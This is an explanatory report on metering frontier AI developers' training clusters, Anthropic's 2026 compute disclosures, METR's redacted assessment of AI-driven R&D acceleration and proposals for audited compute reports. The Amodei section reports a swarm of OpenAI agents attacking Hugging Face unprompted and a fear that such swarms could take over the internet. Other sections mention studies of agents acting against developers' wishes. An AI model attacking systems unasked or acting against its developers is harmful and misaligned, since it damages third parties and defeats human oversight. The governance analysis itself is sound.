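# Whether frontier AI developers would accept metering of their own training clusters

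## What metering a training cluster would reveal, and to whom

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, connected by fast links, that train one AI model together. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic such models need; the best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. People who work on AI policy use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Their clusters contain tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Metering a cluster means measuring how much computing it does, and for what kind of work, in a form that someone outside the company can rely on. Several proposals for governing AI depend on such meters, and therefore on whether frontier developers would accept them.

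*Leading AI companies*, a running collection of data from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. It is less clear which developer has the most computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates suggest that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the range for DeepMind alone runs from the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.5 million, so the ranking at the top is uncertain.

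These companies buy and rent chips lawfully and openly, and no export control aims at them. Policy proposals single them out because the amount of computing in a training run is a rough guide to what the finished model can do, so a dangerous new ability, such as real help with a biological weapon, would probably appear first in one of their runs. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would prefer thresholds based on capability but accepts compute as a useful proxy for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three practical advantages of compute for a regulator: large runs need buildings and power that are hard to hide, a government can withhold chips, and anyone with the right access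 can count operations. But Ansari also compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Three places for a meter

The developer's own job logs are the nearest place to look. Every large cluster runs a scheduler, software that hands out chips to jobs and records which job held how many chips and for how long. The size of a run follows by multiplication:

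total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds × share of the peak achieved

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Running for 90 days at 30 percent of peak, 100,000 of them would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The logs can also show what a job was for, since the staff who launched it know whether it was an experiment or the actual training run. No outside instrument records that directly.

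By default, the developer writes these logs and is the only one who reads them, so an outsider who wants to rely on them needs a way to catch omissions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such method, called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Because the unexplained hours are found by subtracting the explained hours from the total, the method also needs an accurate count of the chips.

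Training can also be metered by the data centre's owner, which is often a different company from the developer. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, to train and run its Claude models. A cloud provider on this scale already knows what hardware a customer has and for how many hours, because it bills for it. Ansari rates such records as usable today but limited, because each provider sees only its own premises. If a developer rents from two clouds and owns a third site, neither provider can see all of its compute. When Google or Meta trains on its own machines, the data centre owner is also the developer,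 so its records are another form of self-reporting.

It can even be unclear which company an hour of computing belongs to. Developers also sell their models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the capacity behind those sales, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not. A meter that added up each company's payments would have counted this capacity for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, even though both used it in the same way.

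Besides the bill, a data centre's network traffic and electric power use can be measured. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers devices that intercept data moving between the chips. These could show far more about the work but would be harder to build and secure.

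Power is the cruder signal, but it can reveal that a facility is training a model. In each step of a large training run, about once a second, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Answering customers' queries produces no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a whole facility's power supply and looked for this cycle with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did nothing to disguise the work, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Six months earlier, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for this kind of detection. The new figures come from modelled power traces, however, and other work with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

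An inspector could clamp a power meter onto a supply cable and read it without trusting the operator. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that power and bandwidth meters cannot verify what computation is running inside. Bills and power readings are also less contentious than other information a landlord could pass on. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that a US government demand for users' encrypted data through their compute providers would raise Fourth Amendment questions about searches and First Amendment questions about speech.

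The remaining place to put a meter is the chip. Current chips already contain counters for their own activity, but *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that software under the operator's control reads them. To meter itself for outsiders, a chip would need attestation, which is a signed, cryptographically checkable statement of its identity and the software it is running. The meter's designers would choose who could read it, perhaps the chip's maker or a regulator. In principle, such a meter could count every operation and confirm which program performed it, though the stronger versions still need years of research.

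### Location checks and off-switches

Governed chips are AI chips with a built-in feature that lets an outside party check or limit their location or use. Proposals for them often combine metering with two other things. One is location verification, which checks that a chip is in the country or at the site where it should be. In the version Ansari considers closest to use, trusted servers at known places send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart accordingly treat finding the chips and ruling out a large training run as separate goals, each with its own methods. A frontier developer whose chips are in a well-known building in Texas could pass every location check regardless of what it was training.

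The other is licensing, under which a chip works normally only while it holds a current signed permission. One design that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1 percent of its performance when the permission lapsed. Unlike a meter, which only provides information, a licence lets someone intervene. In some designs the meter and the off switch are the same circuit, which counts down an allowance of operations as the chip works and stops it at zero. Baker and colleagues urge caution about such combined tools and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of the switch.

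The governed segment is all AI computing that runs on governed chips or is metered in some other way. It could include most of the world's AI compute and still miss every frontier training run, because Epoch AI's figures suggest that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's total.

### What a reading could give away

A rival that obtained the readings could most easily learn when a training run began and how large it is. The start date would help the rival estimate when the run will end. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons for them not to exceed roughly nine months. Size is easy to estimate from power. Epoch AI estimates about 1.7 million H100-equivalents from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity alone. That is an annual figure for the whole company, and a rival would learn much more about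 the next model from a live reading at one site.

Developers are more secretive about how they divide their computing power. Some of it serves customers, and most of the rest goes to capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable. This includes pre-training (learning from a vast body of text and other data), reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that earn a score) and many experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs behind released models. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 percent of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu could calculate those two shares only because both companies had published accounts to list on the Hong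 Kong stock exchange.

If most of the money goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can avoid much of that spending. A sudden shift of chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning would be a strong hint. The value of such hints is less certain. Companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs because they have fewer dead ends to pay for. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

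Readings can also expose hardware efficiency, the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a run achieves. A rival who knows the number of chips, the hours and the FLOP can calculate it from the equation above. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, and a company at the top of that range would finish the same run on the same cluster in less than half the time of one at the bottom. Efficiency also complicates metering because experiments and reinforcement learning tend to use chips less efficiently than pre-training does, so their share looks larger in chip-hours than in FLOP.

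Fine-grained power readings reveal the most. In the model Kimpson and colleagues use, the frequency at which power draw rises and falls depends on the size of the AI model, the amount of data in each step and the hardware. A monthly electricity total would hide these engineering details. Gargiulo and Kulp report that researchers have reconstructed the architecture of neural networks from the physical signals of the chips running them.

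Coarser readings would reveal less, but they may not be detailed enough for verification. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and serving, would not be enough to guard against covert development. He is writing about rival states, a harder case than a company dealing with its own regulator. He proposes recording the work in detail and keeping the record on the developer's premises. The verifier would receive only cryptographic fingerprints of the record, and could later demand a check of random samples in a sealed environment.

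### What a developer stands to lose and gain

The most obvious risk of a meter is that it could leak the company's secrets and its customers' data. A badly made device could give thieves a new way in.

Developers may also worry about outside control. Even if nothing leaks, whoever reads the meter gains some influence over the company, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralise power as well as information. A developer may reasonably ask whether a reader who can only observe now will later be able to stop some of its work.

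Metering would also add overhead and could cause downtime. Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance will require a system that costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a company spending at Anthropic's rate, 1 percent of the yearly compute bill is about $400 million. If installing the system idled all of that computing, the company would waste nearly $110 million a day.

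Metering would also benefit developers by giving them assurance about their rivals. A developer that would slow down if the others did currently has no good way to know whether they have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the world would benefit from the option to slow or pause frontier development, and The Decoder read the report as a case for a pause that others can verify. A developer gets this assurance only once its rivals are metered too, but if it goes first, it exposes its own readings immediately.

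A developer could gain public trust from metering without waiting for its competitors to accept it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that credible outside audits could bring better safety and more confident investment and deployment. Metering might also improve security because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, much of the hardware that would make readings trustworthy is needed anyway to protect developers' models from sophisticated attack.

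Finally, metering might help developers avoid harsher rules. Baker and colleagues argue that governments adopt blunt policies when they cannot check how people use chips, and they cite American export controls that restrict harmless uses along with military ones. By the same reasoning, a developer that can prove what its cluster did gives a government an alternative to banning large runs outright. The drawback for the developer is that the same proof would make a strict limit easier to enforce.

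## What Anthropic disclosed about its computing in 2026, and what it withheld

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing among different uses. Seven weeks later METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published a study of the company's research, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Together, the two documents show which facts one frontier developer will release and which it withholds.

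### The September measurements

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models. Five days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic included compute partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and a possible lever in a future slowdown. Anthropic therefore accepts the premise behind metering, at least if developers slow down together.

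The post also gave figures for Anthropic's own computing in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development, and research led by AI took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Adding the two figures would be a mistake because the first is based on the work's purpose and the second on who led it, so a safety experiment run by an AI could count toward both.

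Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much compute research used in total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the quarter that includes July. At 6 percent of research compute, safety work would have cost about $720 million a year if research took 30 percent of that spending, and nearly $1.7 billion if it took 70 percent. Nor can anyone work out from these shares when a training run began, how many chips it used, or whether there was a large run that week.

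A further weakness, more important for a slowdown, is that this kind of percentage can stay the same when total research falls. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for audited compute reports, gives an invented example of a developer that spends 64 percent of all its compute on capabilities research and 4 percent on other research. The smaller part is about 6 percent of the two together, much like Anthropic's safety share. Suppose this developer switches two thirds of its research chips to serving customers and cuts both kinds of research by the same proportion. Its total research would shrink by two thirds, the kind of change a slowdown would aim for, but the smaller part would still be about 6 percent of it.

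Anthropic chose the measures, defined the categories, picked the week and did the counting. The definitions leave it a lot of discretion, because much research makes a model both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that advances capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helped safety. Under that rule, many developers' safety shares would probably fall. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition either.

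The July snapshot was of little use to a competitor because it averaged over a week, gave no totals and was two months old when it appeared. A regular series would be more revealing, since a rival could see how the shares changed. Anthropic said it expected its numbers to change if developers coordinated on pace. It also announced a plan to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access to its staff and systems. Under the plan, evaluators from several organisations would see roughly what the company's internal risk teams see, and would monitor measures like these.

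### What METR saw

By then METR was already working inside the company. Anthropic had invited it, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), while preparing to go public. The resulting assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much faster the company's models are improving and how much of the change is due to AI.

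METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, headcount, training compute and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list of what they received, including measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, and forecasts for a future model. Outsiders could therefore read the kind of figures a meter would produce, but the figures came from Anthropic's own records, and METR took no measurements of its own on the cluster.

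Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores. Scores on the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a version that included models from all developers gave 1.4.

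METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could strike out any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts because the confidential material "could accelerate other AI developers."

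Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the cuts in similar terms. According to Brinsa, he conceded that they left outsiders less able to check METR's findings, but argued that the details had commercial value and that a competitor could use them to speed up its own research. Because Anthropic has just asked its industry to slow down, helping a rival go faster is a safety problem for it as well as a business one. Either concern would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell from them which one motivated the company.

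METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the evidence METR could not discuss: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the gain from better methods rather than more chips), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could discuss benchmark scores (including some for models Anthropic had not released), remarks from interviews, and its own overall judgements. Anthropic mostly let METR publish how good its models had become, but not how they got there, what was limiting further progress, or how good it expected the next ones to be.

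In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Anthropic's head of scaling also declined to describe what goes into building a model with good research judgement. He did say that the newest model had better judgement than any before it, though still worse than that of an average researcher at Anthropic.

None of the withheld items is simply a quantity of computing. But a meter could give one of them away. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the usual accounting:

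effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Effective compute stands for a model's overall capability, and the multipliers stand for improvements in method. Suppose benchmarks imply that effective compute rose tenfold between two models, and a published meter reading shows that the second run used four times as many FLOP as the first. A rival could divide ten by four and estimate that Anthropic's methods became about 2.5 times as efficient. This is an estimate of algorithmic progress, one of the things Anthropic removed. It would be rough, because benchmark scores translate only roughly into effective compute, but it would improve with each run. A developer that publishes its benchmark scores therefore has good reason to resist publishing run-by-run totals, but much less reason to resist giving them to a regulator in confidence.

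The missing material might not have settled much, since METR says a lot of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Still, readers have to rely on METR's account of what it contained, so METR's independence matters. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

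### Why these facts and not others

One explanation is that Anthropic risks less by publishing shares of its compute than by publishing details. The July percentages and most of the redactions fit this explanation, but a dropped check fits it less well. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how the company's compute was split between capabilities and safety, which is close to the share Anthropic published in September. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. Bot Mutiny, which reports the change, gives no reason for it.

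Part of the answer may be that verifying a share takes much more work than publishing it. To confirm that 6 percent went to safety, an auditor has to look at the jobs behind the number. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a log would record each research job's owner, chip type, time, code and data, which are exactly the details a developer guards. Yet Anthropic had already shown METR its pre-training measurements and forecasts, which are at least as sensitive, so fear of what METR might see does not explain the decision very well. Staff time might explain it better, as might doubts about whether the categories would withstand inspection. The 6 percent remains Anthropic's own unchecked estimate, which doesn't amount to metering.

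A less charitable explanation is that a company discloses what flatters it. The safety figure counts against this, because 6 percent looks low for a company that presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety. Anthropic also did not stop METR from publishing the finding that AI is speeding up AI research, which alarms people worried about losing control of AI. But that finding may appeal to investors, who would want to own a company whose models improve twice as fast as before, and METR's report came out in the month for which Anthropic had planned its share sale. Even the low safety share is useful to Anthropic, because it supports Amodei's argument that no developer can slow down by itself.

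Documents that Anthropic wrote without outside involvement are better evidence for the uncharitable view. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa describes Anthropic as less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning line.

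METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the published evidence was not enough to show this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report also relied on internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and readers could not examine either.

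These are small tilts towards reassurance, and the public knows about them because Anthropic let METR describe them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, so it could apparently have removed the comparison between the two August versions. It seems to redact information based on competitive value, and its own summaries seem to err towards reassurance.

A second review provides a weak test of that conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) dealt with the danger that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. A company mainly concerned with its image might have interfered more on that subject than on benchmark trends. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, without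 the broad access of the later study, so their text may have contained few trade secrets to remove.

### Research compute and the cause of the speed-up

The gaps in the public evidence soon produced a dispute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the chips on which researchers test their ideas. He uses a model in which progress in software depends on both researchers and machines:

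software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have more ideas worth testing, so an extra chip earns more. If chips cost the same however many the company adds, its best response is to add research compute until an extra chip earns only what it costs. In this model, that happens when research compute has also grown by a factor of K. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. Since the two contributions multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to their exponents, 55 percent to AI and 45 percent to chips. The 80 percent that METR attributed to AI therefore splits into 44 points for AI itself and 36 for the additional compute. The other 20 points are still unexplained.

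The result depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. With K = 10, a tenfold rise in research compute beyond its earlier trend would multiply progress by about 2.8, on top of a factor of about 3.5 from labour. If research compute only doubled, it would contribute a factor of about 1.4, and AI's share of the combined gain would rise from 55 to about 80 percent. Tadepalli finds so small an increase hard to believe a year into the speed-up, because he thinks frontier developers worry about how to allocate compute every month. He grants that chips probably become more expensive as a company wants more of them, since it has to buy them or take them from training runs and customers. But the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80 percent.

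His exponents are also open to challenge. If labour counted for 90 percent and compute for 10, METR's estimate would be almost unchanged. Tadepalli replies that companies should spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, and that by Epoch AI's estimates they spend less on staff than on research compute. That is a sensible check, but Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from other spending at Anthropic, the company in dispute.

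Some of the interviews in METR's report support him. One researcher felt limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code. But METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can keep adding chips.

Estimates of how capable the AI is also depend on the undisclosed figure for research compute. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, starts from the doubling in overall progress. She reasons that because training compute did not grow faster, the multipliers must be growing two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute has stayed on its earlier trend, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, she puts the present figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic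 staff said about twelve in informal polls. But if research compute had also tripled relative to its trend, a threefold gain in labour, rather than a ninefold one, would be enough to make the multipliers grow three times as fast. The public evidence does not rule out either case.

A rival explanation requires neither. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments begun that year, points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and was perhaps the same one-time gain. METR acknowledged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but believed that AI had become the main cause by October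 2026. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for that belief are redacted.

Metered totals would help with the first argument more than the second. A monthly figure for all research compute, in chip-hours adjusted for the type of chip, would show whether that compute doubled or rose tenfold, and would reveal little about any particular run. It would remove the largest unknown, though it would not determine the exponents. To test nostalgebraist's explanation, one would want to know how compute was split between reinforcement learning and pre-training, and when the split changed. Rivals would find that split more useful than the total, although figures from 2025 must be losing their value quickly.

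Tadepalli thinks the answer favours rules that restrict research compute. It also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible to attribute the speedup to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but Tadepalli's numbers make the second condition less clear-cut. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and it also holds the compute records that would inform that decision.

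### The share filing and other developers

Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the same threshold, Cotra reports. That same week, she published her view that the company had already met it. US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic risks more by getting a sentence wrong there than by getting a percentage wrong in a blog post.

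Share listings can also lead developers to disclose facts about their computing that they would not otherwise publish. Denain and Wu used such disclosures from MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely on reports in The Information that the company projected a 2025 operating loss of $5.2 billion, before depreciation and similar items, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Regular accounts would give outsiders a firmer basis for estimates, but in dollars rather than chip-hours. Spending may not track chip-hours closely, because a developer can rent some chips at much higher prices than others.

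Little comparable information is available for Anthropic's largest competitors. Epoch AI breaks down spending into research compute, other compute and remaining costs only for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, the companies for which it had enough data. The breakdown does not cover OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

In a pilot exercise early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR was investigating whether AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, and a developer can allow such an investigation without revealing how it allocates its chips.

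## The proposal for audited disclosures of computing use

Anthropic's July figures covered one company for one week, and no outsider had checked them. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that every frontier developer publish such figures every two weeks and let an independent auditor verify them. By then the heads of several developers had spoken in favour of slowing down, but none had a good way to tell whether the others were slowing down.

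### Why developers wanted a check on each other

In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists among the signatories Amodei and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, along with OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company, pointing to its own research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models.

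In September, Amodei turned the request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought another year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make models reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

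Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

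Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and says that all four agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. The plan's one firm commitment bound only Anthropic, and none of the three steps, as Amodei set them out, mentions measuring or limiting compute, so a rival could support the whole plan and still keep its job logs closed.

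On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, Deutscher (2026) quotes their view that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. She also reports that OpenAI had delayed its next flagship model, much as Anthropic had.

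Altman and Brockman's limit applies to what a model can do, so enforcing it would mainly require a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower score is better. Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he conceded the measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

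This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up information to make coordination easier, although OpenAI chose what to give up. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But a perplexity score covers only a model that the developer has chosen to measure and report, so it can't rule out another, undisclosed training run. Publishing perplexity also makes it riskier for OpenAI to publish the size of each run, because a competitor with both numbers could estimate the efficiency of OpenAI's methods more accurately than from benchmark scores.

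### The speed limit in Amodei's second essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's statement, outlines a law for frontier developers. The law would require them to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, to undergo outside testing, and to admit embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

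Amodei also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After building a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the shorter period to commercial pressure on the company, though Amodei said it might grow. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Parekh notes that Amodei described such steps as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them.

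Neither the five principles nor the voluntary steps that Parekh lists include a cap on research compute or an audit of how Anthropic uses it. The closest measure is Anthropic's current practice of keeping its most sensitive models on restricted clusters for security. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project regards the missing cap as a serious weakness. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses his group's forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days, beginning in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce these delays to about two and four weeks respectively, assuming it stays in force throughout the period of rapid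 progress. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days.

These are medians from very wide distributions, but the last one has a simple explanation. Researchers keep finding better methods while the run is on hold, so when it starts it produces a better model than it would have six weeks earlier. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up of unused progress a software overhang. It can cause a sudden jump when training resumes, and until then somebody could steal it. He therefore prefers to restrict the experiments as well as the big runs, which means restricting research compute.

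Checking a waiting period would also require compute records. According to Lifland, an auditor would have to establish that none of the company's internal jobs use the restricted model for capabilities research, and that researchers aren't using the version sold to customers or another company's product instead. The auditor would also have to account for all of the company's chips, since the forbidden work could otherwise run on the ones left out. Restrictions on training runs have the same problem. Lifland concludes that almost every plan for slowing down, short of switching the chips off, depends on verified records of how developers use their compute.

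### From job log to audited report

The AI Futures Project calls such records verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland argued for them on 10 November, and Dean and Larsen set out a method a week later.

The developer starts by logging every workload on its chips, with its owner, chip type and hours. For jobs that run a finished model, the log also records which model, how much text it processed, and whether the output will later be used in training. It includes a transcript unless the customer's contract bars the developer from retaining data. The entry for a research job identifies any AI agent that started it and any further jobs it started. These links matter because agents now do a lot of the research. An employee's question to a coding agent may look like minor everyday use, but the agent may then launch a large experiment.

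Next the developer converts its chip-hours to a single unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, because newer chips do much more work per hour. Suppose a company uses 1,000 hours on new chips for research and 3,000 hours on H100s for customers, and each new chip does the work of three H100s. Research then takes 25 percent of the raw hours but 50 percent of the converted total. The right ratio depends on the kind of work, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they used.

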